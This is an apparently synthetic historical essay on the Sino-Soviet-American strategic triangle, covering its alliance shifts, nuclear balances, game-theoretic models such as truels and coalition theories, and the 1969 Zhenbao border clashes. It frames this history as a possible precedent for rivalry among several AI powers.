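# The Sino-Soviet-American strategic triangle as a precedent for several AI powers

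## The three powers and their changing relations from 1949 to 1991

From the late 1960s to 1989, the United States, the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China formed what political scientists call a strategic triangle, in which relations between any two powers depend on each one's relations with the third. All three had nuclear weapons. China entered the Cold War as a Soviet ally, then quarrelled with Moscow while still at odds with Washington. It moved towards the United States in the 1970s and normalised relations with Moscow in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union broke up.

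The case also interests people who expect several AI powers, meaning states whose governments or companies can build and run AI systems at or near the frontier of capability. They often use nuclear history to think about how such states would threaten and restrain one another, but most of that history involves only two powers. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, observed that nearly all accepted wisdom about nuclear deterrence comes from the contest between Washington and Moscow, and argued that this is too narrow a base. Unlike that contest, the triangle shows what a state does when it must consider how a third power will react before it threatens a second. Both older nuclear powers also considered, at some point, destroying China's young weapons programme. That is close to the situation behind Mutual Assured AI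 Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. But warheads are not AI systems, and the likeness may turn out to be shallow.

### How the Sino-Soviet alliance broke down

The Sino-Soviet alliance began with a treaty signed on 14 February 1950, a few months after Mao Zedong's Communists won the Chinese civil war. For thirty years, each side was to give the other military help if it was attacked by Japan or any state allied with Japan, which was understood to mean the United States. Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet atomic test when Mao visited for the treaty, and Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, take the treaty's promise of help "with all means at its disposal" as a deliberate hint of nuclear protection. By Gerson's account, Moscow also lent China $300 million at 1 per cent interest,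 sent thousands of military personnel and handed over missile and aircraft technology.

Sino-Soviet relations first visibly suffered over ideology. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed speech to the Soviet party congress. Mao had resented Stalin for treating China, in Mao's view, as a son and not as a brother. But an attack on Stalin threatened Mao's own authority at home, and Mao defended him as 70 per cent correct. Over the next few years Chinese criticism grew into the charge of "revisionism", the claim that the Soviet Union had abandoned Marxism. By 1964 Mao was calling the Soviet Union a dictatorship of big capitalists.

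The doctrinal dispute between China and the Soviet Union was hard to separate from their rivalry over who should lead world communism. Mao came to think himself better qualified than any Soviet official, and Khrushchev thought him envious. The Soviets had already proposed joint radio stations on Chinese soil when China asked in 1958 for help building its own submarines, and they offered a jointly owned fleet instead. Mao saw this as a plan to control China militarily, and later dated the split to that year. The quarrel became public in 1960, when Khrushchev and the Chinese delegate Peng Zhen argued at a Romanian party congress, according to Lumen Learning's *The Sino-Soviet Split*.

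Soviet nuclear aid to China mattered most for what came later. In 1954 Khrushchev agreed to help China with peaceful atomic energy, which brought a research reactor, a cyclotron and training for scientists. Mao meant from the start to use this help as the base for a weapons programme. In October 1957 Moscow promised China a prototype bomb. It withdrew that promise on 20 June 1959, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left China.

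Historians disagree about why Khrushchev gave China so much nuclear aid and then stopped. An earlier account by Victor Gobarev described him as a romantic believer in world revolution who slowly realized that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia, working from newly opened Chinese files, argue that Khrushchev gave Mao nuclear technology in return for political support, which he needed in the power struggle after Stalin's death and again after rivals tried to remove him in June 1957. Once he was secure, the aid seemed too much to give in return. Meanwhile, China had shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, in the summer of 1958 without consulting Moscow, and had failed to hand over a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study.

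The timing supports Shen and Xia, since Moscow expanded the aid each time soon after Mao had been useful. But timing is only indirect evidence, and both versions include fear of Mao's recklessness. In 1959 Moscow said that continued aid would endanger its test-ban talks with Washington. Its diplomatic letter is weak evidence of the real reason, but Beijing believed the letter's painful implication that the Soviet Union now put its relations with the West first. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 confirmed the suspicion. The cut-off slowed the Chinese programme without stopping it, and Shen and Xia think it may have stiffened Mao's resolve. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

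The border dispute came last. Under the Treaty of Peking of 1860, the Amur and Ussuri rivers formed part of the eastern boundary, but the two governments disagreed about where in the rivers the line ran. China placed it along the main channel, while the Soviet Union placed it on the Chinese bank, which made every river island Soviet. Beijing also called the treaty "unequal", saying tsarist Russia had forced it on a weak China. Talks in 1964 nearly succeeded. Soviet negotiators accepted the main channel, which would have given China some 400 islands, but Moscow would not sign until the two sides had also agreed on the islands near Khabarovsk. Then on 10 July Mao told a group of Japanese socialists that China had not yet presented its bill for Vladivostok, Kamchatka and other lands east of Lake Baikal, and the Soviet delegation went home.

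Mao later said the remark was a few "blank shots" meant to improve China's bargaining position. Gerson doubts this because Mao often recast blunders as strategy, and the doubt seems fair. Gerson also treats the territorial dispute as more a symptom than a cause of bad relations. Beijing had left the matter alone while relations were good, and Zhenbao, the Ussuri island where the two armies fought in March 1969, is uninhabited and often under water.

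The Soviet build-up turned a quarrel between the two Communist parties into a military confrontation. Moscow had 14 divisions near the border in 1965 and between 27 and 34 by 1969, some 270,000 to 290,000 men. From 1967 it added nuclear missiles with a range of about 500 miles. China had more troops there, about 59 divisions, but they were lightly armed and lacked motor transport. In August 1968 Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, which became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. China's leaders feared that their country, which was also socialist, might be next.

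### Washington and Beijing without relations

China could not turn to the United States for support. After the Nationalist government lost the civil war and fled to Taiwan in 1949, Washington continued to recognize it as the government of all China. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and from the mid-1950s a treaty committed the United States to defend Taiwan. Recognizing Beijing would have meant abandoning an ally, and Beijing would not accept relations that left Taiwan a separate state.

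Chen and Wilson write in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, their introduction to a set of translated Chinese documents, that China and the United States communicated mainly through occasional meetings of ambassadors in Warsaw, which had stalled by 1968. In one of the documents, a conversation with an Australian Communist in November 1968, Mao listed the American forces around China: half a million men in Vietnam, more than 70,000 in Korea, and others in Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines and Thailand. He named both the United States and the Soviet Union as countries that could start a war. For most of the 1960s, China was on bad terms with both larger powers, while those two were at least signing agreements with each other.

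### Changes of alignment, 1964 to 1991

In a strategic triangle, the pivot is the power that has better relations with each of the other two than they have with each other. Rapprochement is a move by two hostile states towards working relations, and here refers mainly to the United States and China from 1969 to 1972. Détente is the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Normalization is the restoration of full diplomatic or party relations.

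| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 1964 | China tests a nuclear weapon while at odds with both larger powers |
| January 1966 | A Soviet treaty with Mongolia opens that country to Soviet troops |
| August 1968 | Soviet forces invade Czechoslovakia; Beijing fears it may be next |
| March 1969 | Soviet and Chinese troops fight on the Ussuri |
| February 1972 | President Nixon visits Beijing, sealing the rapprochement |
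| May 1972 | Nixon signs arms limits in Moscow; the United States is now the pivot |
| January 1979 | The United States and China normalize relations |
| February 1979 | China invades Vietnam, a Soviet ally |
| December 1979 | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan and détente collapses |
| 1982 | Beijing proclaims an independent foreign policy and resumes talks with Moscow |
| December 1987 | Washington and Moscow agree to scrap their intermediate-range missiles |
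| May 1989 | Mikhail Gorbachev visits Beijing; China and the Soviet Union normalize relations |
| June 1989 | The Chinese army crushes the Tiananmen protests; American sanctions follow |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves, and the triangle loses a corner |

### What each power had in about 1969

The three powers had very unequal nuclear arsenals, and the American figures are much more reliable than the Soviet ones, with the Chinese figures the least reliable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives an official count of American warheads, excluding retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Only outside estimates exist for the other two. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which copies a table by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, lists 50 Chinese warheads and 10,538 Soviet ones for 1969, though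 the Soviet estimate is not reliable to the last digits.

Estimates of Soviet strategic warheads, the ones on long-range missiles and bombers, give an idea of the error. The Pentagon's public estimate in September 1969 was 1,350. Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* put the number at 1,815 for the end of that year, and a later edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (1997), raised it to 2,036. Rapid Soviet deployment in the last months of 1969 may explain part of the gap with the Pentagon's estimate, but not the difference between the two editions. Norris and Cochran call their Soviet data tentative and note that American agencies disagreed among themselves because of secrecy, different counting rules and bureaucratic politics.

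Estimates for China are less reliable. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, complain that Beijing still refuses to release basic information. For 1985, the Norris and Kristensen table lists 425 Chinese warheads, while Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists 222. In 2006, Norris and Kristensen halved their estimate of China's current stockpile because of new information. The figure of 50 for 1969 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that hardly affects the comparison, since even 100 Chinese warheads would have been about one for every hundred Soviet ones.

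| About 1969 | United States | Soviet Union | China | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 27,552 | about 10,500 | about 50 | Official count for the United States; estimates for the others, with China's the weakest |
| Means of delivery | 1,054 intercontinental missiles, 656 submarine missiles, 399 bombers | 1,053 intercontinental missiles, 221 submarine missiles, 157 bombers | Bombers and a few shorter-range missiles; nothing intercontinental | Soviet figures come largely from American intelligence; Chinese numbers are unclear |
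| Armed forces | about 3.5 million | 3 to 4 million | 3 to 6 million | Depends on which units count as soldiers; very wide for China |
| Economic output (United States = 100) | 100 | roughly 40 to 55 | roughly 8 to 20 | Depends on how one converts roubles and yuan into dollars |

Gerson writes of rough parity between the two large powers in delivery vehicles. By Norris and Cochran's count, that holds for land-based missiles, where they differed by one. The United States had three times as many missiles on submarines and two and a half times as many bombers as the Soviet Union. The low figure for Chinese output comes from market exchange rates, and the high one from comparing what money would buy in each country. Purchasing power is the better guide to how large an army a poor state can feed, while exchange rates are the better guide to how much foreign technology it can afford.

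### The basic terms of deterrence

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something. The 1950 treaty was meant to deter anyone from invading China by raising the prospect of Soviet help. Compellence means using a threat to make an opponent do something, as when Moscow hinted at nuclear attack in 1969 while pressing Beijing to return to the border talks. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give way in public, whereas a state that has been deterred can say it never planned to attack.

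A disarming strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, or the plants that make them, before they can be used. Bombing China's handful of nuclear sites in 1969 would have been a disarming strike. A preventive attack is made now because the attacker expects its rival to be more dangerous later. American officials discussed such an attack in the early 1960s, to destroy the Chinese nuclear programme before its first test. A single raid can be both, because the first term describes the target and the second describes the motive.

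Second-strike capability is the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. The United States clearly had it because it kept roughly 60 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, where an attack on silos and airfields could not reach them. Norris and Cochran put the Soviet share at only 15 to 20 per cent; Moscow relied more on the number of its land-based missiles. In 1969 China had no missile submarines, and its leaders did not trust their few weapons to deter a Soviet strike.

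These Western definitions differed from the Chinese ones. The traditional Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, means intimidating an enemy by military force, which Gerson considers closer to compellence. A Chinese leader could therefore order an attack and sincerely consider it deterrence, while a Soviet leader would see it as an attack.

### The evidence and its weak points

Declassified records are the best evidence for how the triangle worked. American files are plentiful, but the central archives in Moscow and Beijing were still hard to access when Gerson wrote. Historians therefore often have to infer motives, especially Soviet ones, or draw on American intelligence reports and messages that survive in East European archives. Chen and Wilson published fifteen Chinese documents and extracts on 1968 and 1969, but acknowledged that these do not fully explain why the border fighting broke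 out or how it affected the turn to Washington.

Memoirs fill some of the gaps, but hindsight can distort them. Khrushchev reportedly came back from Beijing in 1954 saying that conflict with China was inevitable. The source is a book by the Soviet diplomat M. S. Kapitsa, published in 1996, decades after the Sino-Soviet split.

Negotiating records show what delegates told one another, but much less often show why their leaders settled. Soviet military budgets are hard to estimate because weapons are hard to count and also hard to price, as Soviet planners did not pay market rates for tanks. Formal models produce clear answers by assuming that each state knows what it wants and roughly what its rivals will do, but the misreadings of 1969 cast serious doubt on that assumption. Simulations don't reproduce the stakes of a real crisis, because the players know that nobody will die.

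Researchers can compare the triangle with other rivalries, including statistically, but the Cold War produced only one set of three nuclear powers that shifted sides like this. With only one case, they cannot tell how much of what happened was due to there being three powers and how much to Mao's leadership of China. Gerson therefore draws possibilities from the 1969 crisis but does not use it to predict how any later pair of nuclear states would behave.

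## Formal models of rivalry among three powers

When three powers compete, any two can combine against the third, whereas a contest between two powers leaves nobody for a coalition to oppose. Butte (2026), in *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, credits this point to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The third power can also learn from how the other two treat each other. If Moscow threatens Beijing, Washington learns something about Moscow, and it can help either side or take advantage while both are busy. The presence of a third power may therefore turn an otherwise fairly safe threat into a mistake.

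### Four patterns of friendship and hostility

In *The Strategic Triangle*, the political scientist Lowell Dittmer (1981) argued that three powers form a strategic triangle only if their relationships are linked and each power recognizes that all three matter strategically. He described three patterns. In a *ménage à trois*, all three powers are on good terms. In a romantic triangle, one power, the pivot, plays the other two off against each other. In a stable marriage, two powers are partners and shut out the third. A fourth pattern, added later, covers three powers that are all enemies of one another.

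To compare the positions, one can score each friendly tie +1 and each hostile tie −1, and add up each power's own two ties.

| Pattern | Sum of a power's own ties | The same, minus the tie between the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way friendship | 2 for each | 1 for each |
| One pivot, two rivals | Pivot 2, rivals 0 | Pivot 3, rivals −1 |
| Two partners, one outsider | Partners 0, outsider −2 | Partners 1, outsider −3 |
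| Three mutual enemies | −2 for each | −1 for each |

The pivot and a member of a three-way friendship get the same score under the simple sum, since both have two friends. Dittmer still ranks the pivot's position highest because its two friends are each other's enemies. Each fears that the pivot will side with the other, so both have to offer something for its goodwill. In a three-way friendship, any two powers can manage without the third. The last column accounts for this by subtracting the tie between the other two powers. A power therefore scores higher when the other two are enemies, and the pivot alone has the highest score.

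That adjustment treats a quarrel between the pivot's two friends as always useful to the pivot, which is doubtful when both friends have nuclear weapons. The pivot wants them to need it, but it doesn't want them to fight a war that could spread.

To explain why patterns change, Dittmer argued that powers try to preserve an arrangement with a treaty or a common ideology, and that crises then test the commitment. The Sino-Soviet alliance fits this account well. It had both the 1950 treaty and a shared ideology, and China strained both when it shelled Jinmen in 1958 without consulting Moscow.

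Dittmer deliberately left out domestic politics, arguing that a state's reasons for following a pattern do not affect the pattern's logic. This is reasonable for a model, which can show which outcomes are possible if states want certain things. But a model cannot show which outcome occurred or why. Only the historical record can show which state was the pivot and what it gained.

### Who joins whom

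Scores for friendship don't account for how strong each player is. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of coalitions based on strength. He assumed that a stronger player can dominate a weaker one, that partners add their strengths together, and that every player wants to dominate as many others as possible, both inside and outside its coalition.

Suppose A has strength 4, B has 3 and C has 2, so that any two together are stronger than the third. Without alliances, A dominates both B and C, and B dominates C. B gains nothing by joining A, which would still dominate it. If B joins C, it still dominates C and also gains dominance over A. C dominates nobody alone, so it gains from either partner. A wants an ally, if only to keep B and C apart, and has no preference between them. Caplow therefore expected A or B to ally with C rather than with each other, which would put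 the weakest player on the winning side.

The sociologist William Gamson made a narrower prediction in 1961 by assuming that partners share the winnings in proportion to their strength. B would then get 3/7 of the prize with A but 3/5 with C, and C would get 2/6 with A but 2/5 with B, so B and C choose each other. Gamson found that this accounted for the results of experiments by the psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff, in which three players with unequal weights bargained over alliances and how to divide a single prize.

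Other experiments gave less consistent results. David Kline reviewed those in which any two players outweigh the third and found evidence for two outcomes. In some, the two weaker players united and split the prize according to strength. In others, all three pairs formed equally often and split it equally. The second outcome makes sense because the weights 4, 3 and 2 do not affect who wins. Any pair wins and no single player does, as if all three had equal weight, so a player who sees this has no reason to prefer a weak partner. Kline also warned that extraneous features of the experiments, such as unequal status among the players, could have produced the findings.

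Flaherty and Arenson (1978), in *A test of two theories in the initial process stage*, put every participant in the strongest position in a computer-simulated game. The women's choice of partner fitted a model based on weighted probabilities better than one based on bargaining, while the men's choices fitted neither. An alliance of the weaker players therefore looks like a common result of one kind of game rather than a law of behaviour.

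Caplow's theory is hard to apply to the strategic triangle because its prediction depends on how one measures strength. In about 1969 the United States had more warheads and more economic output than the other two powers together, so by Caplow's reasoning it already dominated both and needed no partner. By number of soldiers, any two powers probably outweighed the third. If the United States ranked first and China last, and any two could outweigh the third, then Caplow's theory allows the Sino-American rapprochement, which joined the strongest power to the weakest, but Gamson's theory doesn't. Caplow's theory also doesn't account for governments leaving a coalition after its first success.

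### The three-way duel

A weak player may also do well by staying out of a fight. The standard illustration is the three-way duel, or truel. Futility Closet (2010) gives a version from David Silverman's 1971 book *Your Move*, in which Silverman asked whether it held a lesson for international relations. Red hits the target one time in three, Black two times in three and Gray every time. They take turns firing in that order until only one is alive. Ammunition is unlimited, and a player may fire into the air.

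If Red ends up in a duel with Gray and fires first, Red wins with chance 1/3, since Gray never misses. If Red duels Black instead and fires first, Red wins with some chance *p*. Red hits at once with chance 1/3, and both miss with chance 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which returns them to the start. So *p* = 1/3 + (2/9)*p*, which gives *p* = 3/7. If Black fires first, Red has to survive that shot, so Red's chance drops to 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7.

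Now suppose that Red fires into the air. Black has to aim at Gray, because Gray would otherwise shoot Black, the more dangerous of the two opponents. With chance 2/3 Black hits, and Red gets the first shot in a duel with Black. With chance 1/3 Black misses, Gray kills Black, and Red gets one shot at Gray. The survival chances are:

- Red: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, about 40 per cent
- Black: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, about 38 per cent
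- Gray: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, about 22 per cent

Red, the worst shot, is the most likely to survive, and Gray, the perfect shot, is the least likely. Red would lower its chances by trying to hit either opponent, because a hit gives the next shot to the one who remains. If Red hits Black, Gray kills Red, and if Red hits Gray, Red has only a 1/7 chance of surviving against Black.

| Red's first shot | Red's chance of survival |
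|---|---|
| At Black | 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, about 26 per cent |
| At Gray | 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, about 31 per cent |
| Into the air | 25/63 = 75/189, about 40 per cent |

How far this result holds depends on the rules. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* studies a version in which chance decides who fires next. Missing on purpose no longer helps, but everyone still aims at the best remaining opponent. With hit rates of 100, 80 and 50 per cent, the survival chances are 29, 35 and 36 per cent, again in reverse order of skill. For most combinations of hit rates, though, the best marksman is still the most likely to survive. The game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, quoted in Math Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), concluded that optimal play can be "very sensitive to slight changes in the rules". They also found that some results hold despite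 such changes, including that the best marksman is at a disadvantage and that pacts are fragile.

The assumptions fit nuclear states badly, starting with what the players want. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) assumed that each player wants above all to survive and then wants as few others as possible to survive. They studied players who never miss and games with a fixed number of rounds. Under those rules it is never an equilibrium for all three to hold their fire, because at least one could do better by shooting. If all three fire simultaneously in each round, restraint can be stable, but only under an enforceable agreement. Nobody could enforce one on Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but none of the three needed to destroy the others to be safe.

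In a truel, a duel among three shooters, a dead shooter cannot fire back, but a state with second-strike capability can retaliate after an attack. China could not count on having that capability in 1969, so a Soviet disarming strike on it would have been the closest equivalent in the triangle to a shot in a truel. But China was also building more weapons, an important change that the model leaves out because a shooter's aim never improves while waiting.

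Deaile's *The Problem with Three* applies the truel to the United States, Russia and China today. Deaile casts China as the weakest shot, compares its promise not to use nuclear weapons first to firing into the air, and points out that the real aim is for everyone to keep their guns holstered. Deaile also recommends that the United States be the fastest and most accurate gunfighter. This advice may be right on other grounds, but the truel does not support it, because the most accurate gunfighter, Gray, has the worst odds of the three.

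### Matching two rivals at once

Planners who expect to face two rivals together may want as many weapons as both combined. The three powers cannot all achieve this. Let their arsenals be *a*, *b* and *c*, all greater than zero. The requirement is that

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*, *b* ≥ *a* + *c*, and *c* ≥ *a* + *b*.

At most one of three powers, with positive strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, can match the other two combined. If the first two powers both could, then *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, which is impossible because *c* is positive. In 1969 the United States exceeded the other two combined, with more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union and China together.

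If all three powers try to match the combined arsenals of their two rivals, the race has no natural end. Deaile gives 1,550 each as the limit on American and Russian strategic warheads when he was writing. If China, which has fewer, also reached that number, the United States would need 3,100. Russia would then need 4,650, and China 7,750, after which the United States would have to build more.

Arsenals can keep growing even when states only partly match their rivals. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races showed that three states can be unstable as a group even if each pair would be stable on its own. If each of two states wants 100 warheads plus 0.6 for every one its rival has, they settle at 250 each, since 100 + 0.6 × 250 = 250. With three states, each responds to two arsenals at once, so if all three add a warhead, each then wants another 1.2. Their arsenals grow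 without limit, even though each state still wants only 0.6 warheads for every one a rival has.

American strategists now face a version of this problem with Russia and China, and much of their disagreement is about what the weapons are for. If the United States wants to be able to destroy both rivals' nuclear forces, it needs more weapons whenever either rival adds some, and its rivals can see that build-up as preparation for a disarming strike. If it only wants to be able to retaliate, it needs enough surviving weapons to do intolerable damage to each rival. If 200 are enough for each, it needs 400 surviving weapons, however many warheads the rivals own. All three powers can meet a requirement of that kind at the same time. The total force needed still depends partly on the rivals' arsenals, because two attackers working together might destroy more weapons on the ground, but hiding or moving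 weapons may solve that problem better than building more.

In July 2021, U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, asked whether deterrence theory changes when the country faces two nuclear-armed near-equals, and what would happen to strategy if the theory stayed the same. NSI (2021), a research company, devoted a report to these questions. More recent work is mostly about timing. *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026) sets out the questions for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, including how American choices in a regional war should allow for a second adversary that takes advantage of the war. *Sequencing Over Simultaneity* (Danby, 2025) argues for dealing with rivals one after another. Danby thought the American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 had opened a brief opportunity to avoid fighting China,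 Russia and Iran at once. Sequencing makes the matching problem easier only if the rivals allow the United States to deal with them one at a time.

### Deterring two challengers

The most detailed recent model, in Zagare's *Double deterrence* (2023), addresses how much a second adversary matters. The paper, written in support of Strategic Command, considers one defender of the existing order and two challengers. Zagare thinks two-player theory is good enough if the challengers have unrelated disputes with the defender or act together. The new case is one in which the second challenger acts only if the first has already upset the existing order.

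In the game, the first challenger either leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand, which the defender can comply with or defy. If the defender defies it, the first challenger either backs down or presses on, and if it presses on, the second challenger decides whether to join the conflict. If the defender complies, the second challenger can make a demand of its own.

The outcome depends on the players' preferences. A staunch defender would rather fight than give in to the first challenger, while a submissive one would give in. Either kind may or may not resist a later demand from the second challenger, so there are four types of defender. The first challenger may be determined to press on, hesitant, or cautious. A cautious challenger presses on only if it expects the second to join. The second challenger also has three types, which differ in how willing they are to exploit a crisis. Combining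 these types gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 games.

Zagare solved each game by working backwards from the last move, at first assuming that all the players know each other's types. The status quo survives in 26 of the 36 games. It fails in six where a determined challenger faces a submissive defender, and in four where the first challenger is cautious but can count on the second to join. The second challenger's type determines the outcome only in those four. Nothing suggests that the types are equally common, so four in 36 is not a probability, and cautious challengers with opportunistic partners might be the usual case.

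When the players are unsure of one another's types, the second challenger matters most if the defender's and first challenger's threats are both only partly believable. Zagare places these dangerous conditions around the time a rising challenger catches up with the defender. Publicly dismissing an opponent's threats can itself deter that opponent. Zagare suggests that when Mao belittled American resolve in the 1950s and called the United States a "paper tiger", he may have wanted American leaders to think that China would not give way, whatever he privately believed.

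Zagare advises concentrating on deterring whichever challenger will move first. The wider theory behind the model also favours minimum deterrence over building more weapons than one could use. Minimum deterrence means relying on a small nuclear force that might get only a few weapons through. On that view, the United States does not need to match the combined arsenals of Russia and China.

The conclusion depends largely on the order of moves. Since the second challenger can act only after the first, stopping the first is bound to stop both, and Zagare admits that the result "in retrospect seems obvious". Zagare also assumes that a staunch defender would rather fight both challengers than yield to one, and does not know whether the conclusion would hold under a weaker assumption. In the model, the third player can only make things worse for the defender, but in the Cold War triangle, a Soviet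 leader thinking of attacking China had to worry that the United States might help the Chinese.

*Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models one challenger facing a great power and its partners. The challenger does not know how much a war would hurt each defender. If the great power gains more from fighting, deterrence improves, but the partners leave more of the work to it. A larger or more capable coalition can be better or worse at deterring the challenger, depending on how far the great power dominates it. By this logic, an American tie with China would not necessarily have made Moscow more careful, even if all three governments had understood the tie in the same way.

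Other recent work examines whether three-way rivalry has any general rule of stability. Garg (2026), in *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*, treats a crisis as a ladder with nuclear war at the top. Two sides take turns to climb, each moving up at least one rung and at most *m*, and whoever reaches the top loses. The side to move loses if its opponent plays correctly whenever the number of rungs left is one more than a multiple of *m* + 1. With steps of one or two rungs, these numbers are 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. With four rungs left, a side can leave three or two, but its opponent can then leave one, and the first side's next step starts the war.

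Garg finds no comparable rule for three players, because the result depends on who sides with whom and on how ties are broken. Garg takes this to support the view that a world of three powers is harder to analyse and plausibly less stable. The difficulty is real but may be less deep than this suggests, since Butte proved that a logic for three-player games with coalitions reduces to one for two players. However, the logic tests what a given coalition could achieve and does not predict which coalition will form.

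The claim about stability is weaker. AFSTRAT A5's *Asymmetric Core*, a short notice of US Air Force research, goes further, calling stability "mathematically impossible" among three major nuclear powers surrounded by regional ones. It argues that the game has an empty core, meaning that under any agreement, some group of players could do better by breaking it. That shows why alignments might keep shifting, as they did between 1950 and 1989, but shifting alignments need not lead to war. Garg's missing rule doesn't show that war is more likely either, because the players in that model have to escalate at every turn, while real governments can stop or de-escalate.

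## The 1969 border crisis in declassified records

In 1969 the Soviet and Chinese governments escalated their border conflict in several steps and then stopped. Historians can follow most of these steps in declassified records, but they still largely have to infer the decisions made in Moscow.

### From Zhenbao to Xinjiang

China began planning an attack more than a year before it made one. On 5 January 1968, four Chinese died in a skirmish on Qiliqin, an island north of Zhenbao. They were the first deaths in a long series of border scuffles. China's Central Military Commission told its northern commands to prepare a counter-attack at a politically convenient time and place. According to Gerson, troops went to Qiliqin and prepared to attack, but Soviet patrols thinned out and the troops found no targets. The clashes resumed the next winter around Zhenbao, where Soviet guards fired warning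 shots on 9 February 1969. Ten days later, the General Staff and the Foreign Ministry approved a plan to strike there. Mao also approved it and had Premier Zhou Enlai oversee it.

Zhenbao suited the planners because it lay on the Chinese side of the main channel, which made China's claim strong. It was also about 100 metres from the high Chinese bank and about 400 metres from the Soviet one. The troops had orders to strike suddenly, leave quickly and bring back proof, such as captured weapons or photographs.

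On the night before 2 March, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug foxholes on the island and ran a telephone wire back to their bank. Around 11 in the morning, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards walked across the ice in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. A Soviet patrol came to order them off, as patrols usually did. The Chinese stood in two rows. The front row, which seemed unarmed, scattered. The second row then opened fire, and the hidden soldiers joined in. After nearly two hours, Soviet reinforcements drove the Chinese back to their bank.

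Each government immediately blamed the other. In a protest published as Pravda's *Soviet Diplomatic Note* (1969), the Soviet government called the fighting an armed provocation by the Chinese authorities. American analysts at first took no side, but *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, shows that by 21 March the CIA had concluded that Beijing "triggered" the incident. The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong also describes a well-planned Chinese attack, and his account carries extra weight because it still contradicts official Chinese accounts.

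Mao seems to have wanted one sharp attack to deter further Soviet pressure. Zhou told the regional commander that China was fighting a local border war and did not want to expand it. But the attack surprised Soviet leaders and made them wonder what a much weaker China might try next.

Soviet forces probably started the second battle, on 15 March, although the CIA first thought that China was contesting the Soviet presence. The battle lasted nine hours. About 2,000 Chinese troops faced at least 50 Soviet tanks and armoured carriers, and Soviet forces fired some 10,000 artillery rounds. They also used the Grad, a truck-mounted launcher with 40 rocket tubes, for the first time. Most of the Russian accounts that Gerson consulted say the leadership in Moscow authorized the Grad after a debate, but two say that a commander at the border acted alone. If those two are right, Moscow did not decide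 to send what looked like its most dramatic signal of the battle.

That day Mao told colleagues that China's nuclear bases should prepare for air attack. In the same talk, which Chen and Wilson translate, he said the Soviets knew China would not invade because their country was so cold. He reportedly told the army to stop fighting. Soviet missile forces in the Far East stayed on alert until 20 March, though it is unclear whether Beijing knew.

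Nobody has a reliable count of the casualties.

| Fighting | Soviet losses | Chinese losses | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | About 50 dead | Unknown | Burr; another count says only "more than 31" Soviet dead |
| 15 March | 60 casualties | 800 casualties | Thomas Robinson's estimate of 1981 |
| 15 March | 140 casualties | 39 casualties | Robinson's estimate of 2003 |
| Apparently both battles | Over 200 casualties, at least 91 of them dead | 91 casualties, 30 of them dead | A later count |
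| 13 August | Unclear | 38 dead | Gerson |

Robinson, an American specialist on the conflict, gave two contradictory estimates of losses in the 15 March battle. In the first, China lost about 13 soldiers for every Soviet soldier lost, while in the second, the Soviet Union lost more than three for every Chinese soldier. These figures therefore cannot show whether China learned the intended lesson from superior Soviet firepower.

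After the battle, Moscow offered talks and hinted at nuclear war, often within days of each other. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Zhou reported the next day that the Soviet embassy kept asking for Mao's number while Soviet troops moved near Zhenbao. He advised that Moscow should put any message in writing. Mao agreed and added, "Immediately prepare to hold diplomatic negotiations." Yet Beijing gave no substantive answer to Soviet proposals of 29 March and 11 April until late May. It then demanded that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal, which Moscow had refused to do in 1964.

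In a note of 3 April, Zhou called the latest Soviet moves "an empty show of strength". He still proposed another surprise attack. Chinese forces would let the Soviet guns fire for a few days, then hit them and cause heavy casualties just before Defence Minister Lin Biao's report to the party congress appeared in print.

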